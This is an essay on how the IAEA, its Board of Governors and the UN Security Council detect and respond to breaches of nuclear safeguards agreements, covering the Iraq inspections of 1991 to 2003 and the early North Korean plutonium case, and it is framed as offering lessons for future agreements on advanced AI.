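# From Inspection Findings to the Security Council: Enforcing Agreements on Controlled Technologies, with Lessons for Advanced AI

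## How a breach found by inspectors reaches the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) confines nuclear weapons to five states, and two later treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright. Such agreements need a way to detect breaches and respond to them. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) describes the usual design. International civil servants with technical training check what states are doing and pass any evidence of a breach to a governing body of states. That body decides whether there has been a breach and, in a serious case, reports the matter to a higher authority, usually the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. Anyone drafting an agreement on advanced AI would have to decide whether to copy this process.

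The nuclear procedure has by far the longest record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear activities. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, judged in 2015 that it had more experience of handling breaches than all other international arms control bodies combined. Its rules on inspection are long and detailed, but its rules on what follows an inspection that finds a problem take up only a few paragraphs. Findlay attributes this partly to self-interest, because governments know that any procedure they write for others may one day apply to them.

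### The treaty and the inspectors

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the UK and the US. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and keeps its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. But the technology for nuclear energy can also produce material for weapons. A power reactor produces plutonium as it runs, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can keep enriching it until it is usable in a bomb.

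Article III of the treaty therefore requires each of these states to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, and follows a standard text that the IAEA's governing body approved in 1971. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, an optional supplement from 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

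Inspectors look above all for diversion, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines as taking nuclear material out of peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other explosive devices, "or for purposes unknown". The yardstick for how much missing material matters is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

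The IAEA can judge only whether a state is complying with its safeguards agreement, not whether it is complying with the NPT as a whole. The treaty obliges a state to conclude a safeguards agreement, but Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) argues that breaking that agreement (the "CSA" in the title) is a separate matter from breaking the treaty.

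### From the inspector to the Board

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Findlay thinks it was always naive to expect the process to work this way. In practice, several more people handle a suspicious result, and most of them try to settle it before it goes any further.

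An inspection may turn up something small, such as an observation that does not match the operator's records or surveillance footage that nobody can explain. The IAEA calls this a discrepancy, and the inspector usually starts by asking the operator or the state's officials about it on the spot. If it involves a significant quantity of nuclear material, it becomes a possible anomaly, and according to Heinonen the Director General must be told. Some anomalies involve no missing material. A state may turn inspectors away or alter a plant without notice, a sample may contain traces of nuclear material that the state never reported, or a satellite image may show what looks like an unreported nuclear site.

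Back in Vienna, the inspector briefs a section head, who files a report with the division director and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards. The Statute doesn't mention this deputy, whose post was created later, but the deputy now decides whether a case is credible enough to take to the Director General. By then the evidence usually includes more than one inspector's notes. A team for each country compares inspection results with the state's declarations, satellite images, scientific publications and intelligence from other governments. Intelligence is awkward for an international body to use, but it is hard to do without because, as Heinonen notes, finding a hidden plant usually takes capabilities the IAEA lacks.

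Meanwhile the department writes to the state to ask for explanations and sometimes for extra access, which it may call a "visit" to avoid raising tensions. Every month the deputy signs a list of discrepancies and anomalies for the Director General. Most are minor and result from broken equipment or an inspection trip that did not take place. Cases are harder to judge when the amounts are small but the state is behaving oddly. In the North Korean case, the first gap in the accounts was 60 grams, below the 100-gram threshold for a discrepancy, and staff argued at some length before they told the Director General.

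The Director General then has a choice that the Statute's drafters do not seem to have intended. The Director General can call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital, and if the state explains itself and corrects the problem, the matter can end there without damaging the state's public record. Otherwise the case goes to the Board, often first in an oral report and then in a written one that safeguards staff, lawyers and policy advisers draft together. Since 2003 the Secretariat (the IAEA's staff under the Director General) has not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" in these reports. It sets out the facts and lets the Board decide whether to use the word. Findlay approves because this makes the governments on the Board take responsibility for the accusation.

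Thirteen of the Board's members hold their seats as the most advanced nuclear states in the world or in their region, and the General Conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Governors prefer consensus, but a simple majority of those present and voting can find a state in non-compliance, and no member has a veto. Findlay counts six states that the Board has found in non-compliance: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2005, and again in 2025) and Syria (2011).

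### "Shall" and "may"

Whether the Board must then tell the Security Council is disputed, because the Statute and the standard safeguards agreement use different verbs.

| Provision | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, Article XII.C | The Board finds that non-compliance has occurred | The Board calls on the state to put matters right at once, and "shall report" the breach to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly |
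| Standard agreement, paragraph 18 | The Board decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that there is no diversion | The Board "may call upon" the state to act without delay, even while a dispute procedure is running |
| Standard agreement, paragraph 19 | The Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion | The Board "may make the reports" described in Article XII.C, after giving the state every reasonable chance to reassure it |
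| Statute, Article III.B.4 | The IAEA's work raises questions "within the competence of the Security Council" | The IAEA "shall notify" the Council |

*More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (Ford, 2009) argues that the Board must report non-compliance because Article XII.C says it "shall". Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, also thinks that whether a state has complied is a technical fact for inspectors to establish, and he finds nothing in the article that lets the Board withhold their finding. Some diplomats had argued that the Board could report whenever it chose because the article sets no deadline. Ford thought this a very poor argument, partly because the people making it seemed to want no report at all. He added that an agency that holds states strictly to its rules can hardly ignore the rules that bind it.

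Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, defends the Board's discretion in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. Article XII.C requires the Board to act on non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", so the Board must first make a finding, and a body of governments will bring political judgement to it. Jenkins writes that governors have asked above all whether a breach has implications for international peace and security, since those are the Council's responsibility. Their discretion lets them give a state the benefit of the doubt or hold back a finding during negotiations. He is wary of giving the decision to the Director General. Mohamed ElBaradei, who held that post in 2005, opposed a finding against Iran that year, and Jenkins thinks there would most likely have been none if ElBaradei had made the decision.

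A third reading reconciles the two texts. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, draws on the negotiating history of the standard agreement. Its drafters worried that inspectors would seldom be able to prove diversion, so they wrote paragraph 19 to let the Board use its powers under Article XII.C even when it could not reach a definite finding of a breach. On this account, "may" was meant to give the Board an additional power, not to let it find a breach without reporting it.

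Carlson's reading fits the texts better than Ford's. It gives both verbs a meaning, whereas Ford's passes over the words "which it finds", which plainly leave a decision to the Board. The Board's practice has been looser than either man would like, though, and Heinonen concludes that reporting is in practice at its discretion. The Statute sets no penalty for delay. In most of the earlier cases the report followed within days of the finding. With Iran, the Board made a finding in September 2005 but did not report it until 2006. It made another in June 2025 and waited fifteen months, until 9 September 2026, to vote for a report, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

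The IAEA can also notify the Council under Article III.B.4, which does not require it to find a breach first. Findlay suggests using the article when a state leaves the NPT to build a bomb, when the safeguards system breaks down, or when suspicion is strong but the evidence is insufficient. The Board has also used it to support an ordinary finding of non-compliance. In its 2005 resolution on Iran, the Board found non-compliance under Article XII.C and added that the case raised questions within the Council's competence.

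Diplomats and journalists commonly call this process "referral", but the IAEA's lawyers prefer the Statute's word, "report". The Board does not give up a case by reporting it to the Council. The inspectors continue their work, the Director General keeps informing the Board, and the Council may take up the case alongside them or decline to act.

### What counts as non-compliance, and how much proof it takes

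The argument over "shall" matters more because governments disagree about what non-compliance is. The term "non-compliance" appears in neither the NPT nor the standard agreement. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines it as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. That definition adds little to the term itself and, taken literally, would cover even badly kept records.

The Secretariat does not report every breach to the Board. Jenkins infers from past cases that it separates the breaches the Board needs to hear about from a far larger number of lesser ones by asking whether the breach makes the agreement unworkable, whether it suggests that diversion may have happened, and whether there is any hint of an interest in weapons. Carlson wants governments to agree on a common understanding of non-compliance. He argues that it means a material breach, which is a violation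 of something essential to the agreement's purpose and serious enough to deserve the Council's attention. Under this definition, diversion and refusal to cooperate both qualify. Failure to declare material may qualify, depending on what the material is, how it might contribute to making a bomb, and how well the state explains itself.

Jenkins thinks a precise definition of non-compliance would be dangerous, because no drafter can foresee every way of cheating and a majority on the Board could decline to report an alarming breach on the ground that it fell outside the wording. He also doubts that governments would give up the discretion they now have. Findlay expects any definition to run into trouble in the ambiguous cases where people would most want its help, and that is probably right. Jenkins concedes that the present arrangement also has a drawback. He wants the Board to treat its past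 decisions as something like case law, but the Board does not explain them. When South Korea and Egypt failed to declare nuclear experiments, the Board expressed serious concern without finding either in non-compliance, and a later Board or an accused government has to guess why.

The IAEA does not have to prove that a state used nuclear material for weapons. The drafters of the standard agreement knew that inspectors were unlikely to find a finished weapon, so in paragraph 28 they gave the IAEA the task of detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". If ten kilograms of plutonium are missing and the state cannot account for them, the IAEA does not have to show where the plutonium went or what the state meant to do with it. Carlson interprets diversion as use for a forbidden purpose, so the IAEA need not show that anyone removed material from a building. On this reading, diversion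 also covers material the state never declared, since otherwise a government could escape the ban on weapons by declaring nothing. The IAEA's 2001 glossary described diversion more narrowly, as the removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. The 2022 edition refers to all material "required to be safeguarded", which is much closer to Carlson's view.

An unknown purpose does not prove guilt. Carlson proposes the usual standard in international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities. The Board should find diversion only when the evidence makes it more likely than not, and only after the IAEA has seriously examined any reasonable explanation from the state. When a state has failed to declare material or activities, he would presume that this may be part of a plan to divert, and leave the state to show otherwise. A state might rebut that presumption if the failure came from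 a paperwork error at a university laboratory, but not if it had left an enrichment plant undeclared.

Suppose a state locks the inspectors out, and the evidence they already hold puts the chance of diversion at one in three. The Board cannot find diversion on the balance of probabilities, but under paragraph 19 it only has to find that the IAEA cannot verify that there was none, and the state has made that verification impossible. Carlson treats refusal to cooperate as a material breach, which is enough for a finding of non-compliance without any conclusion about diversion. Without some rule of this kind, a state that was cheating could best avoid such a finding by shutting inspectors out.

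The scope of paragraph 19 is less clear. Jenkins points out that inability to verify could mean that the state has withheld cooperation or, more broadly, that inspectors lack sufficient grounds to rule out diversion even though the state has let them in. Under the broader reading, a state could give inspectors full access and still face a finding. Jenkins reports that in practice governors have accepted evidence, or even grounds for suspicion, without insisting on proof.

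### What the Board and the Council can do about it

The Board has few penalties of its own. If a state fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board can reduce or suspend assistance from the IAEA or its members and call for the return of nuclear materials and equipment. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights, which under Article XIX of the Statute requires persistent violations and a two-thirds vote. A government determined to build a nuclear weapon could tolerate all of these penalties. Findlay notes that the Board has tended not to use them, aware that the state might retaliate by leaving the IAEA, and perhaps the NPT as well.

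The Security Council can do far more, but a report from the IAEA does not oblige it to act. It can ignore the case, as Findlay writes it did with North Korea for some years. It can issue a presidential statement, which expresses the Council's view but is not binding. It can also use a resolution to tell the state to cooperate with inspectors and to ask the Director General for regular reports.

Stronger measures come under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to international peace. The Council's decisions under Chapter VII bind every UN member, including the state in question. Article 41 covers sanctions and Article 42 covers military force. Sanctions may target a whole economy or only the assets and travel of a country's leaders. The Council can also demand more than the safeguards agreement does. For example, it may order a state to stop enriching uranium, which the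 NPT does not forbid. The inspectors then have to report on whether the state is meeting the Council's demands as well as its safeguards obligations.

How much of this the Council can do in a given case depends on its voting rules. The Council has fifteen members, five permanent and ten elected. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the UK or the US. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a resolution through without supporting it. A resolution can also fail without a veto if seven members decline to vote for it. A presidential statement requires the agreement of all fifteen members.

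The five permanent members of the Council also sit on the Board, and diplomats usually coordinate what the two bodies do. However, a permanent member can block sanctions in the Council, while on the Board it can be outvoted. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, with China and Russia voting against. Either of them could block sanctions in the Council, and on the day of the vote both joined Iran in a statement that the Board's decision "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

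## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspections ordered by the Security Council

In July 1991, Iraq became the first country that the Board found in non-compliance. The Security Council had already cut off almost all Iraqi trade in August 1990, within days of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early in 1991, the Council set the terms of a ceasefire in *Resolution 687*. It adopted the resolution on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. Most of the embargo would stay in place until it did.

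No inspector had reported a breach by Iraq when the Security Council ordered inspections in 1991. The IAEA had been checking Iraq's declared reactors and had missed a large secret programme. ElBaradei later compared the agency to "a beat cop with a blindfold", according to Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), a study of the case that draws on recordings Saddam Hussein made of his own meetings. The Council relied instead on intelligence, citing "reports in the hands of Member States" that Iraq had tried to acquire material for a bomb. It assumed there had been a breach and sent inspectors to find out what Iraq had done.

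The Council also tried to keep the Board out of the case by giving the nuclear inspections to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, rather than to the agency itself. Findlay explains that the US did not want Iraq, which then held a seat on the Board, and its supporters there to interfere, especially with the decision on when Iraq had returned to compliance. Blix went to the Board anyway, because Iraq's safeguards agreement was a treaty with the IAEA and Iraq had broken it. The Board voted 31 to 1 for a finding of non-compliance, with Iraq against and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstaining. It then reported the breach to the Council, which already knew of it.

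### Powers beyond any safeguards agreement

Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors mostly visit sites the state has declared, and they have no right to destroy what they find. Resolution 687 gave Iraq fifteen days to list the locations, amounts and types of everything prohibited. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear ones with UNSCOM's help. UNSCOM could add any site to Iraq's list. The inspectors would take possession of the prohibited items or watch Iraq destroy them, and then monitor the country indefinitely. In October 1991 the Security Council also asked for a system to track future sales to Iraq of anything useful for weapons.

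The IAEA usually gave a state the chance to fix a problem before reporting it, and it worried about setting precedents that would apply to its other members. UNSCOM had no member states and only one country to inspect, so it reported every problem it found. In August 1991, when an IAEA team discovered that Iraq had separated plutonium, UNSCOM's deputy head, Robert Gallucci, told the Council without waiting for Blix's approval, apparently because he suspected that Blix would be reluctant to report it. Blix denies that he would have been. Findlay thinks the rivalry did the IAEA some good, since its reports on Iraq soon became more detailed and more sceptical. Blix had also assigned the IAEA's work in Iraq to a special Action Team that bypassed the safeguards department and reported directly to him.

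### How the inspectors found the programme

David Kay, a leading inspector, recalled that the draft report on the IAEA's first inspection, in May 1991, confirmed that the team had seen everything and that the Iraqis had nothing. UNSCOM's experts pressed for some caveats. The IAEA never issued the report, because the second inspection made it out of date.

In late June that second team caught Iraqi lorries carrying large magnets out of a military site and photographed them while guards fired into the air. The magnets were for electromagnetic isotope separation, a method from the 1940s that bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 lands apart from the rest. The method is slow and uses a lot of power, but a country can build the equipment largely by itself. That mattered to Iraq because, after Israel bombed its French-built reactor in 1981, Saddam told his scientists to avoid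 sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies, Pauly writes. The scientists first separated uranium isotopes in January 1986. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months.

In the spring of 1991 Kamel also persuaded Saddam to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew, and he told the scientist drafting the nuclear declaration to leave out everything else. Saddam then had Iraq's stocks of banned weapons destroyed in secret, along with most of the records that could have proved the destruction. He expected a short inspection that would find nothing to contradict the declaration.

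Inspectors kept finding documents, and in September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop a team from leaving a car park with some on the nuclear weapons effort. When inspectors produced evidence, Iraq usually admitted what the evidence already showed, including a planned centrifuge plant at Al-Furat and a site at Al-Atheer where scientists had worked on the design of a weapon. David Kay's team told Iraq to explain Al-Atheer better or lose its eight buildings, and Saddam Hussein gave up the buildings. Iraqi officials went to great lengths to keep secrets they thought were safe. At Rashdiya, the laboratory for the centrifuge programme, workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact copy with no detectable trace of enriched uranium.

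The Council had demanded a "full, final and complete" declaration from Iraq, but Iraq repeatedly had to replace the one it gave. Each new version raised the question of what else was missing. In her history of the nuclear inspections, excerpted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), Gudrun Harrer writes that admitting to a single forgotten machine would only have started the questions again. She thinks Iraq ruined its credibility by disclosing things piecemeal, since with few exceptions it admitted only what the inspectors would have discovered anyway.

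Kamel himself broke the pattern when he fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995. In July, faced with UNSCOM's evidence, Iraq had conceded that it once had a biological weapons programme, but it denied ever having put the agents into weapons. In Jordan, Kamel told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about biological warheads for Scud missiles, the crash programme of 1990 and a network of suppliers in Europe. Iraqi security officials hurriedly listed everything he knew, and Iraq declared all of it. The officials also packed microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and photographs into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and on 18 August hinted to the inspectors that they should visit the farm.

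The inspectors had already got Iraq to admit to a biological programme before Kamel left. His defection was valuable largely because Iraq did not know how much he had said, and so told the inspectors everything he might have revealed. Dick Cheney, the American vice president from 2001, undervalued the inspectors' work when he took the episode as proof that defectors often reveal more than inspectors do.

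### Sanctions with no way out

Sanctions and the threat of renewed war led Iraq to destroy its weapons, let inspectors in and, in November 1993, accept long-term monitoring after objecting for two years that it violated Iraqi sovereignty. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, said in 2003 that sanctions had also kept Saddam from rebuilding his conventional army.

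Ordinary Iraqis suffered under the sanctions. Before the war Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. Resolution 687 allowed imports of medicine, and of food once a UN committee had been notified, but it kept the ban on Iraqi exports, so the country had little money to buy either. War damage had already caused a humanitarian crisis, and *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) argues that sanctions deepened it, punishing civilians for the conduct of a regime they could barely influence. Saddam and his circle shielded themselves from the worst effects. In April 1995 the Council offered to let Iraq raise up to $1 billion every ninety days for food and medicine, but Saddam at first refused because he wanted the sanctions lifted entirely.

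Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the export ban would end once the Council had approved a plan for compensating the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. The paragraph included no criteria for judging completion. Because ending the ban required the Council's agreement, any permanent member could keep it in place by withholding its own. France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions in stages as Iraq complied, while the US and the UK insisted on complete disarmament first.

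The American position hardened in March 1997, when Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations and called for a change of government in Baghdad. Paragraph 22 of Resolution 687 did not make a change of government a condition for lifting sanctions. In October 1998 Congress passed a law making Saddam's removal American policy. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later said that his biggest problem had been "selling cooperation to the Iraqis", because his strategy needed a credible promise to lift sanctions and no American leader was politically able to make one.

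Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he reached the same conclusion. In August 1991 he complained that he had given up his weapons and not received even a piece of bread in return. In 1994 he moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for sanctions relief, but backed down when the US held the coalition together. After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its programmes and asked to enter military sites and presidential palaces. Iraqi officials saw this as a cover for overthrowing the government. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would be under sanctions with or without inspectors.

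Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998, agreed to resume on 14 November under threat of attack, and then stopped again. Pauly writes that Saddam Hussein "kicked out" the inspectors, which is slightly misleading, since they left on 16 December ahead of four days of American and British bombing. Iraq refused to let them return afterward, and for almost four years they had only satellite images and published sources to work from.

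### The return under Resolution 1441

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and Blix, who had left the IAEA, came back to run it. Its inspectors entered Iraq only after the George W. Bush administration had begun to prepare for war. On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, whose full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002).

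The inspectors now had the right to enter any building without notice, including the presidential palaces, which the UN had agreed in 1998 to inspect under special conditions. They could interview Iraqis in private, take them and their families abroad for the interviews, stop all traffic around a site, and demand the names of everyone who had ever worked on the weapons programmes.

Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1441 declared that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach", and paragraph 2 gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's new declaration, together with failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach, to "be reported to the Council for assessment". In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other parties suspend or end the agreement. Resolution 687 had set the terms of a ceasefire, so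 on the American and British reading a material breach could revive the Council's original authority to use force.

This wording was a compromise. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, France and Russia had feared that the original draft would make it too easy to justify an attack. After the vote, ambassadors from both sides assured one another that the text contained no "automaticity", meaning that a new breach would not by itself authorise force. China and Russia stressed that only the inspectors could report a breach. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed that the text contained no hidden triggers, but added that it did not stop any state from acting to defend itself or to enforce the UN's resolutions. The Council had therefore voted unanimously for a procedure without agreeing on what would happen when it ended.

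The procedure also left Blix to decide how much obstruction would justify such a report. He told a television interviewer that one flat tyre on an Iraqi escort's car was an accident, but two or three on the same trip might be serious. He placed the line "somewhere between one and two" because he did not want the Iraqis to hear a more precise answer.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and Blix described an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people for them to interview. By then Iraq had little left to hand over. The inspectors' main discovery was two types of missile, the Al-Samoud II and the Al-Fatah, whose range exceeded the limit by about thirty kilometres, and they began having them dismantled. In February 2003 Blix reported no evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons or significant programmes to make them. In March ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA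 had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA ever reported a material breach. The inspectors withdrew that month, and American and British forces invaded.

The occupation gave a rare chance to check the inspectors' work. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than 1,200 American and British experts, could go anywhere once the initial fighting ended. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, as Kerr reported in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. According to RFE/RL, he could not rule out a few leftovers from before 1991 but thought them unlikely. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004) concluded that the group had confirmed Blix's assessment.

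The two findings were not quite the same, though. Blix could say that his teams had found no weapons, but not that none existed, because Iraq had destroyed the records that would have shown what became of the old stocks. The Survey Group could question former officials who no longer had reason to fear Saddam. It also learned about Saddam's intentions, which no inspection of buildings could have shown. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a part of its report, describes no written plan to revive the weapons once sanctions ended, but it says Saddam's lieutenants understood from his remarks over the years that he wanted to revive them.

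### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq had disarmed but failed to convince anyone of it. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that revealing more about its past weapons would have made sanctions less likely to be lifted, but continued denial would also have kept them in place. She adds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their own officials. As Pauly summarises her account, subordinates feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even when he had authorised it. According to the Belfer Center's notice for her seminar, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered them to cooperate fully in August 1995.

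In a recorded meeting in May 1995, Iraqi leaders debated how much of the biological programme to admit. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, argued for admitting the programme because France and Russia could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Kamel warned against revealing that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. He also expected that after any admission the inspectors would move on to missiles the next day and the nuclear programme the day after.

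His defection three months later is the closest the case comes to an experiment, because it changed how much outsiders knew while Iraq's aims and the sanctions against it stayed the same throughout August. Within days, Iraq disclosed what it had hidden for four years. The response was much as the sceptics in Baghdad had feared. CIA analysts who later reviewed the case found that the disclosures had strengthened the Western view of Iraq as a skilled deceiver, although the reviewers now thought that major concealment had ended in 1995. In their review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), they faulted the agency's analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". According to extracts in Time, Iraq's habit of cheating and then retreating had also made its later statements hard to take at face value, including the true ones.

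The theory fits less well at the start and end of the period. In the first months after the war, Saddam plainly cheated by ordering work on centrifuges to resume. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran that programme, believed at first that the cover-ups were meant to save it for later. He changed his mind only by 1993, when the inspectors had removed so much equipment that nothing was left to save. By 2002, probably no disclosure could have helped. President Bush said publicly that April that he had made up his mind "that Saddam needs to go".

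Pauly adds that the dilemma also depended on the US. Iraq had reason to confess only if confession could end the punishment, and the US never made that believable. This explains 1996 to 1998 better than Iraqi mismanagement does, because by then the leadership had stopped debating what to reveal and was asking whether anything it revealed would matter. Pauly concedes that his account does not explain why Saddam let the inspectors back in 2002, when relief looked less likely than ever. The large army gathering on the border probably does. The men in the recordings worried about what Washington would do with the truth, and Pauly finds no new support in the records for the popular idea that Saddam was bluffing to frighten Iran or his own people.

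The US kept sanctions on Iraq because it distrusted Saddam. Although it was wrong about his arsenal, its distrust was perhaps justified if he did hope to rebuild his weapons one day. Resolution 687 addressed that risk. The export ban would end once Iraq disarmed, but the arms embargo and monitoring would continue. This was a reasonable bargain, and by 1997 the US was openly refusing to keep its side of it.

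### Who declares a state compliant again

Even with goodwill on all sides, someone would have had to declare the job finished, and there was no rule for who should do so. The IAEA Statute sets out how the Board finds a state in non-compliance but not how it withdraws that finding. It is also unclear what would count as proof of compliance. The IAEA has long held that it cannot establish compliance absolutely and has to draw reasonable inferences from the available information.

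By 1997 the nuclear inspectors thought that Iraq no longer had a secret nuclear weapons programme. In October the IAEA issued a 95-page review of six years' work, partly to explain why it had taken so long to reach that conclusion. Findlay describes how governments lobbied over the draft. The American and British ambassadors told Blix to stick to the facts and leave conclusions about compliance to the Council. Robert Einhorn, a senior American official, flew to Vienna several times to contest each issue that the Action Team's leader wanted to close. France, Russia and China wanted the IAEA to stop investigating the past and only monitor. The Secretariat did not give in to either side.

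Blix informally suggested to Council members that they could declare the nuclear part of Iraq's disarmament complete. In his official report, he said only that Iraq's latest declaration did not differ significantly from the "technically coherent picture" his inspectors had put together. The US government feared that a stronger statement would help those who wanted to lift sanctions. But UNSCOM still had serious open questions about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and those alone would have kept the sanctions in place.

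The invasion removed the government that had broken the rules but did not resolve the question of Iraq's compliance. The occupying powers kept the IAEA out, apart from one operation in June 2003 to secure nuclear and radioactive material, and the agency's six-monthly reports to the Council became letters based on satellite images and published sources. In June 2007 the Council ended the inspectors' mandate without declaring Iraq compliant, and left sanctions related to banned weapons in place.

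When American officials asked in 2009 how to close Iraq's case, the IAEA's legal adviser, Laura Rockwood, reportedly told them that the Secretariat had no doubt that Iraq was in compliance but had never formally said so, and that there was no set procedure for doing so. The US mission in Vienna wanted the Board to decide, so that no Director General could clear a state alone. Instead, the Director General, Yukiya Amano, wrote to the Council in March 2010, reporting "excellent cooperation" and Iraq's agreement to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. In December, more than seven years after the invasion, the Council lifted the remaining weapons-related sanctions. The Board never passed a resolution to end its 1991 finding.

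## North Korea: strong evidence, a divided Council and a nuclear arsenal

In North Korea, unlike in Iraq, inspectors were the first to find the breach, which they detected from traces of plutonium. The Board reported it to the Security Council within a year of the first inspection, but the Council did not impose sanctions until thirteen years later, after North Korea had tested a nuclear device.

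North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within eighteen months, but it took more than six years. Meanwhile it started up a small reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. It also built a plant nearby, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory, to dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. The safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992. In its first declaration, on 4 May, North Korea said it had separated plutonium at the plant only once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. This produced about 100 grams, while a bomb takes several kilograms.

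### Dating the plutonium

Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes (sealed cabinets where workers had handled the purified plutonium) and sent the samples to laboratories in Europe and the US. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how chemists worked out when the plutonium had been separated. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about fourteen years. Separation removes the americium, so a fresh batch starts with almost none and gains it at a known rate.

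A batch contains about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241 after one year, about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241, the batch's age in years is roughly ln(1 + R) ÷ 0.0485. If all the plutonium had come from a single operation in the spring of 1990, samples taken in mid-1992 should all have been a little over two years old. The IAEA's results instead pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

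A second test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240. Chemical separation does not change the proportions, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. They did not, which meant that North Korea had also processed other fuel. In a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) later published, Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be two more gloves somewhere. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, and so should have yielded more plutonium.

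North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 laboratory experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how evenly the fuel had burned. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements.

None of the tests could show how much plutonium was missing. It was a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor, but it could be several kilograms if the fuel came from the Yongbyon reactor. Albright put the upper range at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to guess too low.

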